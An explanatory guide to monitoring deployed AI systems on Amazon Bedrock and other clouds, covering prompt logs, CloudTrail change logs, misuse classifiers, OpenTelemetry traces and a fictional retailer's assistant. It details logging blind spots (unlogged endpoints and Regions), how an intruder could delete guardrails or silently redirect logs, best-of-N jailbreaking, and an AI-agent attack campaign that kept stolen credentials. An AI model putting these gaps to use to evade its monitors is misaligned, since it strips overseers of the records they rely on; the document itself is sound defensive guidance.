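# Monitoring deployed AI systems with prompt logs, infrastructure-change logs and misuse classifiers

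## What the three tools record and which questions they answer

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring what it does once people are using it. Tests before release take place in controlled settings and miss some behaviour, because a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions and real users write things that no tester thought of. Organisations that run AI models for others therefore also monitor the running system, with tools including prompt logs, infrastructure-change logs and misuse classifiers.

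A *prompt log* shows what people or programs sent to a model and what the model returned. An *infrastructure-change log* records changes to the system around the model, such as its permissions, access keys, model version and filters, including when each change was made and under whose credentials. A *misuse classifier* is a program that picks out traffic that looks like misuse by scoring how likely a prompt, a response or a whole exchange is to break a stated policy. Unlike the logs, which keep facts for someone to consult later, a classifier produces a judgement that may be wrong.

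The example here is an imaginary furniture retailer whose website has a customer-service assistant built on a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. The retailer uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from several developers. Anthropic is the *provider*, which develops the model and offers it to others. AWS is the cloud host, and the retailer is the *deployer*, which builds a product on the model.

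### The path of a request

When a customer asks a retailer's application where her sofa is, the application receives the question with her login and looks up her order. It then combines standing instructions about tone and permitted topics (the *system prompt*), the earlier turns of the conversation, the order details and her question into one longer text. At this point the retailer can record everything, including who she is and which parts of the text she did not write, while anyone who handles the text later sees only part of this information.

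The application sends the text to Bedrock. A call and its response together are an *invocation*, which can be recorded in two ways. CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions in a customer's account, records who made the call, when, from which network address and to which model, as AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains. It identifies the caller by the credentials of the retailer's application, so thousands of shoppers appear as one caller unless the retailer attaches its own labels. Model invocation logging stores the full text of the request and response. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this feature is off until the deployer switches it on, separately for each account and each Region (a geographic group of data centres), and the logs are stored in the deployer's own account.

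The request then goes to the model, but on Bedrock Anthropic does not see it. AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that AWS owns and the provider cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* gives this as the reason why providers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. If the retailer had called Anthropic directly, the text would have gone to Anthropic. Buying through AWS does not always keep data from Anthropic, because AWS customers can also buy a product named Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic handles any data retained there just as it does for direct customers.

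The response returns by the same route. The application may trim it, check it or act on it. If the application issues a refund based on the response, only the retailer's own systems record the refund.

No party has all the information. The retailer knows the customer and the purpose, but its records cover only its own traffic, so they won't show whether the same person is trying the same trick on forty other companies' assistants. AWS hosts many of those companies and can run detection on each one's traffic, but it doesn't know who the shoppers are. Anthropic knows the model best but reads none of the text on this route.

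These boundaries depend on commercial arrangements, which can change. In June 2026, customers who wanted Anthropic's newest models on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier models, that text had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since reversed this. Its *Data retention* page describes the sharing mode as legacy, and for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 AWS now keeps the text itself and may have its own staff review it. In November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the text in cloud storage they control and automated systems scan it there. AWS operates those scans on Bedrock, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your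 data* (2026). Anthropic receives an alert when a scan finds something but cannot open the data behind it, its head of frontier safeguards told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In under six months, the company whose staff might read a suspicious conversation with this family of models changed from Anthropic to AWS, and to the customer itself for those in the new scheme.

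### Metadata and content, management events and data events

An *invocation log* is any record of model calls. It may hold metadata alone or metadata and content. Metadata covers who made each call, when, which model they used and how many tokens it involved (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text length). Content is the words, images or files themselves. A prompt log is an invocation log that includes content. CloudTrail's sample entry for an ordinary model call contains a user name, a time, an address and a model, but no prompt text. From such entries, the retailer could learn that its assistant made 9,000 calls on Tuesday, but not whether any of them were about a sofa.

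Metadata logs can sometimes contain content. On one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the network addresses to which applications send their calls), developers can attach labels to each call. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* warns that CloudTrail copies these labels word for word, so if a developer puts a customer's email address in a label, the address will also appear in the log.

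Cloud logs also distinguish management events from data events. A *management event* is an action that changes or inspects a resource's configuration, such as creating a project or deleting a filter. A *data event* is an action that uses the resource, such as reading a stored file. AWS CloudTrail logs management events by default. Data events tend to be far more numerous, so CloudTrail logs them only if the customer asks and pays extra.

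For AI models on AWS, the default log records management events, which include some model use as well as infrastructure changes. The terms "management event" and "data event" therefore don't correspond to "change" and "use". Ordinary model calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint count as management events, though they change nothing. The same kind of call through the bedrock-mantle endpoint counts as a data event, as do calls to agents, knowledge bases and *guardrails*, which are Bedrock's configurable content filters.

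If the retailer's engineers move the assistant from bedrock-runtime to bedrock-mantle without changing the logging settings, both logs stop recording its model calls. CloudTrail stops because the calls are now data events, which the existing settings don't capture. The prompt log stops because model invocation logging does not cover bedrock-mantle. The assistant keeps answering customers, so unless somebody checks the logs, the retailer may not notice the missing records until it needs them.

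### Blocking at once and reviewing later

An earlier version of AWS's abuse-detection documentation defined a classifier as a tool that processes a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. When the confidence score crosses a threshold, the result is a *flag*. The possible responses to a flag depend on when the classifier runs.

A real-time classifier runs between the request and the answer, so it can stop the exchange. Bedrock may return an error instead of an answer when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The retailer's own guardrail also runs between the request and the answer, using rules the retailer chose. The classifier has to classify the exchange while the customer waits, usually from that exchange and any earlier conversation, and a mistake can block a customer's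 harmless question about a sofa.

Later review of stored traffic cannot prevent the exchanges it examines, but it can compare them. Anthropic describes two kinds of misuse that it says become visible only this way. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The other is a long campaign, such as espionage or data extortion, whose separate steps look harmless. Help Net Security cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

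Anthropic used this argument to defend a retention rule that it expected customers to dislike, so its two examples deserve scrutiny. Best-of-N is probably the weaker one, because hundreds of calls in a burst from one account might stand out in metadata, without any stored text. For the campaign, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an attacker who spreads the work over many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it can't link those exchanges later.

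Later review can also only find patterns in traffic that was kept. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, while for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it retains all traffic, in both cases for up to 30 days. Keeping only flagged traffic is much less intrusive, but it leaves out any attack in which every exchange passed the classifier, and those attacks are the best reason to do later review.

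### A question that needs all three

The retailer's guardrail normally flags about twenty exchanges a day, mostly from people trying to get other customers' addresses. On Wednesday it flags none, but that alone doesn't establish that the misuse has stopped.

The classifier's output cannot settle this, because a working filter on a quiet day and a missing filter both produce zero flags. Wednesday's prompt log shows that users made the usual requests for addresses and that the assistant started to comply. This rules out a quiet day but doesn't explain why the assistant complied, since a new model version, an edited system prompt or a lost filter could each produce the same transcripts.

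The infrastructure-change log records that at 18:10 on Tuesday, someone using an administrator's credentials from an unfamiliar network address removed the guardrail. (AWS gives nearly the same example for GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, which searches CloudTrail for events such as a user logging in from a new location and removing guardrails.) The retailer can't tell from this entry alone whether anyone lost their privacy as a result. To find out, it can pull the conversations after 18:10 from the prompt log and run the classifier over them, so that staff read a few dozen exchanges rather than thousands.

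Even this depends on where the change happened. An organisation can enforce a guardrail centrally, or an application can name one in each request. If a developer had released a new version of the assistant that no longer named the guardrail, AWS would have had no removal to record, and the evidence would be in the retailer's own release history.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest account of how organisations cope with these challenges. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The workshops had 33, 26 and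 157 attendees, a total of 216, but NIST elsewhere counts over 250 participants and thanks about 200 outside experts.

The NIST report lists difficulties that practitioners raised but does not measure how common or serious each one is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, a year before the changes at Bedrock. Its six categories of monitoring are still useful. NIST did not sort tools into these categories, so the right-hand column below is an inference from its definitions.

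| NIST category | NIST's question | Where the three tools bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Prompt logs, as samples of real answers |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Invocation metadata and infrastructure-change logs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Prompt logs |
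| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Misuse classifiers and infrastructure-change logs |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | All three |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Prompt logs in aggregate, and only indirectly |

Misuse falls into two rows because NIST names it under security but puts violations of terms of service under compliance. Attendees reported that many organisations do not look for these violations.

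Attendees complained that they had no standard to measure their own monitoring against. One wanted a common layer for security and monitoring across providers, and another found it unclear what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. A common layer seems far off, since even Bedrock's two endpoints, which a single company runs, use different event names and categories for the same act.

Logging across distributed infrastructure is difficult because the pieces of one interaction are recorded in separate systems. Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents in which communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant. The retailer has a mild version of this problem because its web application, order database and model service each keep their own records. The evidence is also split by ownership, so developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information",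 as NIST quotes from a Partnership on AI report. Workshop attendees asked more than once who should do the monitoring. Some use doesn't appear in any company log, such as when employees ask an AI service work questions through their personal accounts.

Monitoring may itself infringe privacy, and the practitioners had no agreed way to prevent this. One asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy. The NIST paper cites therapy apps as a case where the text is extremely sensitive. Keeping only the metadata gives limited protection, because timestamps and details of activity could let an outsider work out who a user is even when the identifier in the record reveals nothing. The parties may also be unable to pool their logs, because the logs may contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, and a provider's privacy commitments to its business customers may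 block sharing as well.

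## Recording prompts and model calls

An invocation log normally holds one entry for each model call. The table below shows an invented entry for a call in which a customer asked the furniture retailer's assistant where her sofa was.

| Field | Invented value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:03:11 UTC | Putting calls in order and matching them to other logs |
| Request ID | req-3e91 | Referring to this one call |
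| Caller identity | Role "ShopAssistant", session "web-prod" | Finding out whose credentials made the call |
| Model and version | Claude Opus 4.8 | Checking whether behaviour changed when the model did |
| Settings | At most 500 tokens of output | Repeating the call under the same conditions |
| Token counts | 1,840 in, 10 out | Working out costs and spotting unusually long requests or answers |
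| Request body | The system prompt, the order details and "Where is my sofa?" | Seeing what the model received |
| Response body | "Your sofa left our warehouse this morning." | Seeing what the model returned |
| Stop reason | Finished | Telling a complete answer from one that hit the output limit or paused to use a tool |
| Filter result | Guardrail ran, no action | Checking that the filter ran and what it decided |
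| User label | u-58c1 | Grouping one customer's calls without storing her name |
| Conversation ID | c-7f3a | Joining the turns of one conversation |
| Trace ID | t-90be | Joining everything the application did to answer this one message |

The filter result is useful even when the filter finds nothing. On the Wednesday when the retailer's flags fell to zero, the filter result would have shown that the guardrail wasn't running, without anyone having to read a conversation.

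Bedrock's invocation log has separate fields for the time, request ID, caller, model, token counts, and the request and response bodies. The settings and the stop reason are inside those bodies, and the filter result may be in a different log. The information in the last three rows of the table is available only if the retailer supplies it.

### Setting up the log on Amazon Bedrock

Before the retailer can turn on model invocation logging, it needs somewhere to store the entries. They can go to CloudWatch Logs (a searchable log service), S3 (file storage) or both, but the destination must be in the same account and Region as the calls. The retailer then gives Bedrock permission to write there. AWS's sample policy for S3 lets Bedrock only add files, and only on behalf of the retailer's own account.

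The retailer next chooses which kinds of data to log: text, images, video or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). This choice applies to every model that handles that kind of data. If the retailer also runs an assistant for its human-resources staff in the same account and Region, it can't log customers' conversations without also logging its employees'. To log only the customers' conversations, it would have to move one assistant to a separate account.

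Companies with many accounts usually script this setup. Bhatnagar, in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, provides a template that turns on both destinations, encrypts them and can cover several accounts and Regions. The template also creates a second storage bucket to record whenever someone reads, adds or deletes files in the first. This is a sensible precaution because a prompt log full of customers' addresses is a target for theft. The last step is to send a sample prompt and confirm that it appears in both places, which catches permission errors before anyone depends on the log.

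Bedrock's logging setting is separate for each Region, so a retailer that serves American customers from Virginia and European customers from Frankfurt could easily log only the American customers' calls. Bedrock can also run a call in a different Region from the one that received it. In one of AWS's sample records, an application sent a call to Oregon and the model ran in Virginia. The setting in the Region that received the call, in this case Oregon, determines whether the call is logged.

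Bedrock stores request and response bodies of up to 100 KB, very roughly 25,000 tokens of English, directly in the log entry. It saves images and larger bodies as separate files in S3 and puts a reference in the entry. A retailer that chose CloudWatch Logs alone, with no S3 location for large data, would have entries for its longest exchanges but not their text.

Bedrock fills in every field except the labels. Each call can carry up to 16 labels, with names and values of at most 256 characters, according to AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging*. The retailer could use them for the user label, conversation ID and trace ID in the table. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) says developers have been able to add labels to all four main call types on bedrock-runtime since May 2026. A call without labels still succeeds, so to cover every application,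 the retailer can add them in one piece of code that all its calls pass through.

AWS advises customers to keep personal information out of labels, yet one of its examples labels a call with an email address. A random code such as u-58c1 would also identify the person, but only to someone with access to the retailer's customer database.

### Calls recorded without their text

CloudTrail's entries do not include the text of a model call, but they record the network address the call came from and the software that made it, which the invocation log does not. An investigator therefore needs both logs to see where a suspicious call came from and read its text.

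Because model calls through bedrock-mantle are data events, the retailer has to add a rule to CloudTrail that names the resource types to record. The entries include the caller, the time, the model and the kind of access token.

The other details recorded depend on the request's format. Bedrock-mantle accepts two of OpenAI's formats and Anthropic's. For both OpenAI formats, AWS lists the developer's labels among the recorded fields. For one of them, it also lists the ID of the previous response, which lets staff link successive calls even without their text. For Anthropic's format, AWS lists only the model, the output limit and whether the application asked for a streamed answer (one that arrives piece by piece), so a retailer that calls Claude in this format would apparently lose its customer labels. Searches and alerts that filter on the old endpoint's source name also stop working after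 a move to bedrock-mantle, because the new entries have a different source name.

CloudTrail can also record guardrail checks if the retailer turns on data events for them. In a sample entry from AWS, two guardrails checked one input and detected an email address and, with high confidence, violence. The entry lists these findings but omits the input, so a deployer that keeps no prompts can still have a record of what its filter did. When several guardrails check one call, the entry lists all their findings without identifying which guardrail made each one.

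The missing text is a more serious problem on bedrock-mantle, which invocation logging doesn't cover. An application that uses OpenAI's formats on bedrock-runtime, which logs such calls, may need little more than a new address to move to bedrock-mantle. When a user on the question-and-answer site AWS re:Post asked why calls through bedrock-mantle were missing from the logs, the accepted answer confirmed that this was a known limitation. AWS added traffic metrics for the endpoint in June 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026), but these don't include the text of prompts or responses.

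This gap may come to affect more deployers. AWS (2026) says the software behind bedrock-mantle makes it quicker to add new models to Bedrock. Customers who want those models early may therefore have a reason to use bedrock-mantle. Those who need the text of their calls must record it in their own applications.

### Azure, Google Cloud and OpenTelemetry

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, can record model calls at a gateway called API Management, which sits between a company's applications and the models. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* explains how to turn this on. The gateway logs token counts and the model's name, and can optionally log prompts and responses. It splits messages larger than 32 KB into numbered pieces, up to 2 MB per message, with a shared ID so that staff can reassemble them. Because the gateway reads token counts from the model's response,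 the counts may be missing or wrong if the connection breaks partway through. The gateway also can't log calls that applications make directly to the model, so this approach works only if the company blocks those calls.

Google Cloud saves requests and responses to a table in BigQuery, its analytics database. The deployer turns on logging for each model and location and chooses what fraction of requests to record. Calls to Claude models are logged only if the application uses a regional endpoint rather than Google's global one. Google Cloud also records nothing when a request and its response together exceed 10 MB, so an exchange with a large attachment may be missing from the table. The table has no separate column for the caller. Its time column shows roughly when the response came back, whereas Bedrock's shows when the application made the call, so anyone comparing records from the two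 clouds has to account for the response time.

A deployer can also keep records in its own application, in the same format whichever cloud runs the model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for such records. Its basic unit, the *span*, describes one operation from start to finish, and a *trace* is the set of spans for one piece of work. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of code is enough to start producing spans for calls through OpenAI's Python library, although developers must turn on text recording separately.

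OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of the fields in the table above. It has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered, because these can differ. For example, an application might request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the provider changes the version behind a general name without notice, these two fields may be the only evidence of the change in the deployer's own records. The field for the provider's name is less reliable. Many companies accept calls through OpenAI's software library, so a program that monitors the library may record OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model.

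By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, responses and system prompts, which it considers sensitive and often large. Developers can include them in the span, an option it considers best for settings such as testing before release, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are already met. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then watch for slow responses without being able to read customers' conversations. OpenTelemetry does not yet have a standard format for these references.

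The conventions are also still changing. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, they now have their own repository, where their status is "Development". OpenTelemetry tells makers of older recording tools to keep using the old field names unless a customer opts into the new ones. Two applications in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, so a search for one name will miss the other application's calls.

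### What agents add

Agents are systems in which a model chooses the steps of a task and uses tools to carry them out. They make logging harder because one customer message can lead to many model calls and to actions outside the model.

Suppose the retailer lets its assistant issue refunds, and a customer writes that her sofa arrived torn. The model requests her order, and the application looks it up and sends the result back in a second call. The application then retrieves the returns policy from a document store. A sub-agent, which is a second agent started by the first, examines the customer's photograph and returns a finding that the tear looks real. Finally, the model requests a refund and the application pays it. The prompt log records the refund request, but it records whether the payment went through only if the application sent the result back to the model.

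OpenTelemetry therefore defines separate spans for these steps. A tool span has the tool's name and an ID for that call, and developers can add what the model sent to the tool and what came back. A retrieval span can hold the search query and a list of documents, each with an ID and a relevance score. In the refund case, the document's ID alone might not be enough, because staff could edit the returns policy later. The retailer would need the document's version or a copy of the passage to know what text the model had received. Recording tools often miss actions carried out by an application's own code, so OpenTelemetry asks developers to add those spans by hand.

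OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also includes fields for an agent's name, ID and version, and for the conversation it is part of. The version helps tell records apart when a company changes an agent's instructions or tools but keeps the same model.

These records are of little use unless something connects them. The sub-agent's call looks like any other request to describe a photograph and may not mention a refund. When the customer's message arrives, the application has to create a trace ID for it and pass that ID to every model call, tool and sub-agent. A conversation ID connects the customer's messages to one another, which matters if the customer comes back an hour later and asks for a second refund.

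Developers of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, ran into this problem in 2026. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, their records already contained everything needed to reconstruct a conversation between a user, an agent and its sub-agents, but the identifiers were in a free-form list of tags. Developers could find them only by recognising prefixes such as "ai_agents_caller_runner_". The developer who raised the problem proposed using OpenTelemetry's standard conversation field instead, and most of the work was in agreeing on a field.

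Records of one agent may also be in several places. Until July 2026, AWS's AgentCore, a service for running agents, sent traces to a log shared by all agents in an account and other logs to a separate location for each agent. Jinno reports that since then it has been able to store an agent's traces and logs together. Recording requests through AgentCore's gateway still requires CloudTrail data events, which are off by default. AWS warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of entries.

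### How much text to keep

At 8 KB each, a million calls a day take up 8 GB, or 240 GB over 30 days, before compression. The retailer's 9,000 calls a day would take up only 72 MB, so it would save little on storage costs by keeping less.

Agents can make the log much larger, because an application usually resends the whole conversation with every call. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 5 KB of text, the first request is 5 KB and the last is 100 KB. The log then holds 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 KB of requests, but only 100 KB of distinct text. That averages about 52 KB per call, so a million such calls a day would add about 52 GB to the log daily. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would avoid most of this repetition, but staff could then see what the model received at each step only if the references still worked.

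*Sampling* reduces the volume by recording only a fraction of calls. A 10% sample of the million calls takes up 0.8 GB a day and is good enough for estimating how often customers ask about deliveries, but it is much worse for investigating misuse. If an attacker makes five calls, the sample has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one and a 1 in 100,000 chance of including all five. Sampling whole conversations at the same rate keeps the calls in each recorded conversation together but misses nine conversations in ten.

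Ideally, a deployer would keep every suspicious exchange and a sample of the rest. But a program that decides at the start of a call whether to record it can use details such as the model's name and the server's address, but not the answer, which does not exist yet. To choose by content, the deployer has to hold each exchange until a classifier has scored it, and the classifier's mistakes then affect which exchanges are kept.

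*Redaction* removes or replaces sensitive details before the text reaches the log. OpenTelemetry supports this with a *hook*, code supplied by the deployer that can change messages before they are recorded. Bedrock's invocation logging settings include no such step, so a retailer using Bedrock that wants to redact before storage would have to make its own records.

Redaction can also remove evidence the log was meant to preserve. The retailer's most common misuse is people trying to get other customers' addresses. If its software replaces every address with the word "ADDRESS", the log will show that the assistant gave out an address but not whether it belonged to the person asking. The retailer could instead replace each address with the same code every time it appears. Staff could then check whether the code matched the customer's own record, though anyone with access to the coding system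 could still work out whose address it was. Automatic redaction also misses details in unusual forms, such as a postcode written out in words.

Keeping only metadata takes the least storage. At an assumed 600 bytes per entry, a million calls a day would take up 18 GB over 30 days. The retailer could still see a burst of calls at three in the morning or an unusually long answer, but not what the answer contained. If it built a better classifier next month, it would also have no old conversations to run the classifier on. For a company of the retailer's size, keeping full text for a short period is probably most useful for security. The main argument against it is privacy, which also affects how long the company keeps the text.

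### Missing entries, shared credentials and secrets

A log with missing entries looks much like a complete one, so the retailer has to check it against another source. The simplest method is to compare counts. If CloudTrail shows 9,000 calls on Tuesday and the invocation log has 6,200 entries, logging is probably off in some account or Region.

CloudTrail can record the same call more than once, which makes this comparison easy to get wrong. When an application streams an answer, CloudTrail records one event for the call and another when the stream ends, because the token count isn't available until then. If CloudTrail is also recording Bedrock data events, it makes a second copy of both events. The retailer's 9,000 calls could therefore appear as 18,000 or even 36,000 events. For bedrock-runtime, counting only the management events marked as API calls gives the right number. Calls through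 bedrock-mantle can be missing from both logs, and the retailer would have to look for them in that endpoint's traffic metrics or on its bill.

Even a complete log may not identify the user. Many companies send all their employees' model calls through one internal gateway with one set of credentials, so Bedrock records the gateway as the caller for every call. If someone uses the company's model to write phishing emails, the log will show the emails but not which employee requested them. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* suggests two solutions. The gateway can request temporary credentials for each employee and put the employee's name in the session, which Bedrock then records automatically, or it can add a user label to each call. Labels are simpler for a business with thousands of customers. Both methods rely on the gateway to name the right person, so an attacker who controlled it could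 put someone else's name in the log.

Prompt logs also collect secrets that nobody meant to store. A developer might paste an access key into a prompt while asking for help with an error, or an agent might open a configuration file that contains a password. Anyone with permission to search the log can then copy a working credential. If the retailer uses both of Bedrock's destinations, the secret is stored in at least two places. Redaction software can catch access keys that follow a recognisable pattern, but it may miss an ordinary password, which looks like any other word. The owner has to replace any key or password that reaches the log, even after the entry is deleted, because someone may already have read it.

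## Recording changes to the system around the model

An assistant's answers can change because its users have started asking for different things, or because someone has changed the model, its instructions or its filters. An infrastructure-change log helps staff tell these causes apart, especially if each entry records the values before and after the change, who made it, when and from where. An entry such as "the deployment role lowered the violence filter from high to low at 18:10 UTC" would be much more useful to the furniture retailer than "someone edited the guardrail".

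The changes below matter most for an AI system. The examples assume that the retailer runs its assistant on Bedrock and keeps the system prompt in its own application.

| Kind of change | Example | Where to find the record |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and keys | A developer gains the right to delete guardrails | CloudTrail |
| Model version | The assistant moves to a newer Claude model | The application's release history |
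| System prompt | A new line tells the assistant to keep answers short | The application's release history |
| Filter settings and thresholds | Someone lowers the violence filter | CloudTrail |
| Connected tools | The assistant gains a tool for issuing refunds | The application's release history, or CloudTrail if it runs as a Bedrock agent |
| Request routing | Calls go to a different endpoint or Region | The application's release history or gateway settings |
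| Logging configuration | Someone stops Bedrock storing text | CloudTrail |

CloudTrail records requests to AWS, so it covers the settings that AWS stores for the retailer. If the system prompt is in the retailer's own code, AWS receives it with each model call and has no separate change to record. The retailer also has no record of changes that AWS or Anthropic makes to the servers that run the model.

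### Management events on Bedrock

CloudTrail records the caller, time and network address for each configuration change, as it does for model calls. According to AWS, the entries also show whether the credentials belonged to the account's root user, an ordinary user, a temporary role or another AWS service. The log files don't list events in order, so anyone reconstructing a series of changes has to sort them by time.

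Change logs often omit the old value. AWS's *UpdateGuardrail* describes an update request that contains the new denied topics, filter strengths and blocking messages, but not the ones they replace. A log entry based on that request can at best show that the violence filter is now set to low. To learn the earlier setting, the retailer has to find the previous update or keep its own copies of the configuration.

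That previous update may be too old to find, because AWS keeps management events in the console for only 90 days. For a longer record, the customer has to create a *trail*, which delivers log files to S3 storage, where they stay indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. AWS recommends a trail that covers every Region. *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, a check in the cloud-security tool Prowler, warns that without such logging, changes to prompts, guardrails and agents can become invisible.

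The default log records only part of some changes. On bedrock-mantle, starting a fine-tuning job (further training of a model on the customer's examples) is a management event, and AWS lists the base model and the training file among the recorded details. Uploading that file is a data event, which the default log omits. The retailer could therefore find out who started the training but not who uploaded the examples, even though a bad set of examples could change the model's answers more than any filter setting.

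### Code review and deployment history

The best record of changes to the system prompt is usually the retailer's code repository. Version-control software such as Git stores every version of a file and can show which lines each change added or removed, which gives the before and after values that CloudTrail lacks. A code review adds who approved the change and, if the team is disciplined, the reason for it.

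Neither record shows when customers first received the new prompt. A developer might merge a change on Monday, and the company might release it to a tenth of the servers on Wednesday and the rest on Friday. The deployment history should include the start and end of each rollout and the share of traffic it covered. Otherwise, staff could compare Monday's conversations with Tuesday's and wrongly conclude that the change had no effect.

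Automated deployment also makes it harder to tell who made a change. If a program releases all of the retailer's updates, CloudTrail records that program's role every time, and staff can identify the person only from the code review. The two records need a shared reference, such as the ID of the code change. The retailer could also label each model call with its release number. Staff could then sort conversations by the release that produced them, without matching timestamps across two systems.

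Some changes to settings appear in neither the repository nor CloudTrail. Many companies use *feature flags*, switches that change a running application without a new release. If an employee uses one to send half the customers to a different prompt, the change will be recorded only if the flag system keeps its own history.

### Changes that deserve an immediate alert

Most changes are routine, and staff who get an alert for each one will soon stop reading the alerts. A change to the logging should still trigger an alert every time, because it can hide any later activity. Elastic, which sells search and security software, publishes a detection rule for such changes called *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*. The rule runs every five minutes and searches CloudTrail for actions that delete or overwrite Bedrock's invocation-logging settings.

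Overwriting the logging configuration may be harder to notice. The request in AWS's *PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration* sets the log's destination and has separate switches for text, images and video. An attacker could send the retailer's prompts to their own bucket, or turn off only text logging, and logging would still appear to be on.

An engineer moving the logs to a new bucket would set off the same alert. Elastic therefore tells staff to check whether the person is an approved administrator, whether a change request exists and whether the company owns the new destination. Staff should also look for model calls by the same identity after the change, since those calls may be missing from the log. A company that keeps no change requests will have a hard time telling an attack from maintenance.

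For filters, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* covers deleting or updating a guardrail, and deleting or replacing the settings that enforce one across an organisation. An update can make a filter stricter or weaker, so someone has to read the new values. Elastic lets customers exempt identities that routinely make such changes. This reduces routine alerts, but if the retailer exempts its deployment program, it will get no alert when an attacker uses that program's credentials to change a guardrail.

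The retailer should also have alerts for changes to the CloudTrail trail and for new permissions to alter logs or filters. Elastic advises limiting permission to change guardrails to a few administrative roles, which also makes unexpected use easier to spot.

These alerts depend on accurate log entries. Both of Elastic's rules match only successful actions, but *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) reported that CloudTrail was recording some failed Bedrock calls without an error code, as if they had succeeded. A rule that relied on those entries could raise an alert for a change that never happened.

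An alert on logging changes also will not catch an intruder who changes no settings and calls a model in a Region, or through an endpoint, where invocations are already not being logged. The retailer needs to check regularly which Regions and endpoints are in use, as well as set alerts on changes.

### Keeping the log out of an administrator's reach

Someone who can remove a guardrail may also be able to delete the record of the change. AWS warns that anyone with its full-access CloudTrail policy can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions in their account. If the log files are stored in the same account as the assistant, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login may be able to delete them.

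AWS's *Security OU* recommends a separate account used only for storing security logs, with *immutable* storage, where nobody can alter existing records. S3's Object Lock provides this by preventing files from being changed or deleted for a set period. The retailer's engineers could run the assistant without access to this account, and an attacker would have to break into both accounts to change the assistant and erase the record.

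CloudTrail can also help detect tampering. For each log file, it calculates a *hash*, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. It lists these hashes in a digitally signed digest file, according to AWS. An investigator can later recalculate a file's hash and compare it with the signed one. The digests also let the investigator confirm that CloudTrail delivered no files during a given period, so an attacker can't delete files and make it look as though none were delivered.

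These protections apply only to entries that reach the archive. If an attacker turns off the trail before removing the guardrail, the archive will be intact up to that point but won't include the removal. The remedy is to send an alert as soon as the trail is turned off, so that staff have a chance to react while the attacker is still at work.

Write-once storage suits change records better than prompt logs. Change records are small and mostly about employees and programs. Prompt logs contain many of customers' own words, which the retailer may have to delete before the storage lock expires.

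### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. None came from an attacker or a change to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes the faults in unusual detail, though no outside party has checked its account. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large models in the Claude family.

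| Fault | Start | Models affected | Extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix first deployed on 4 September |
| A bad setting made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Not published | Rolled back on 2 September |
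| New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 for certain, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

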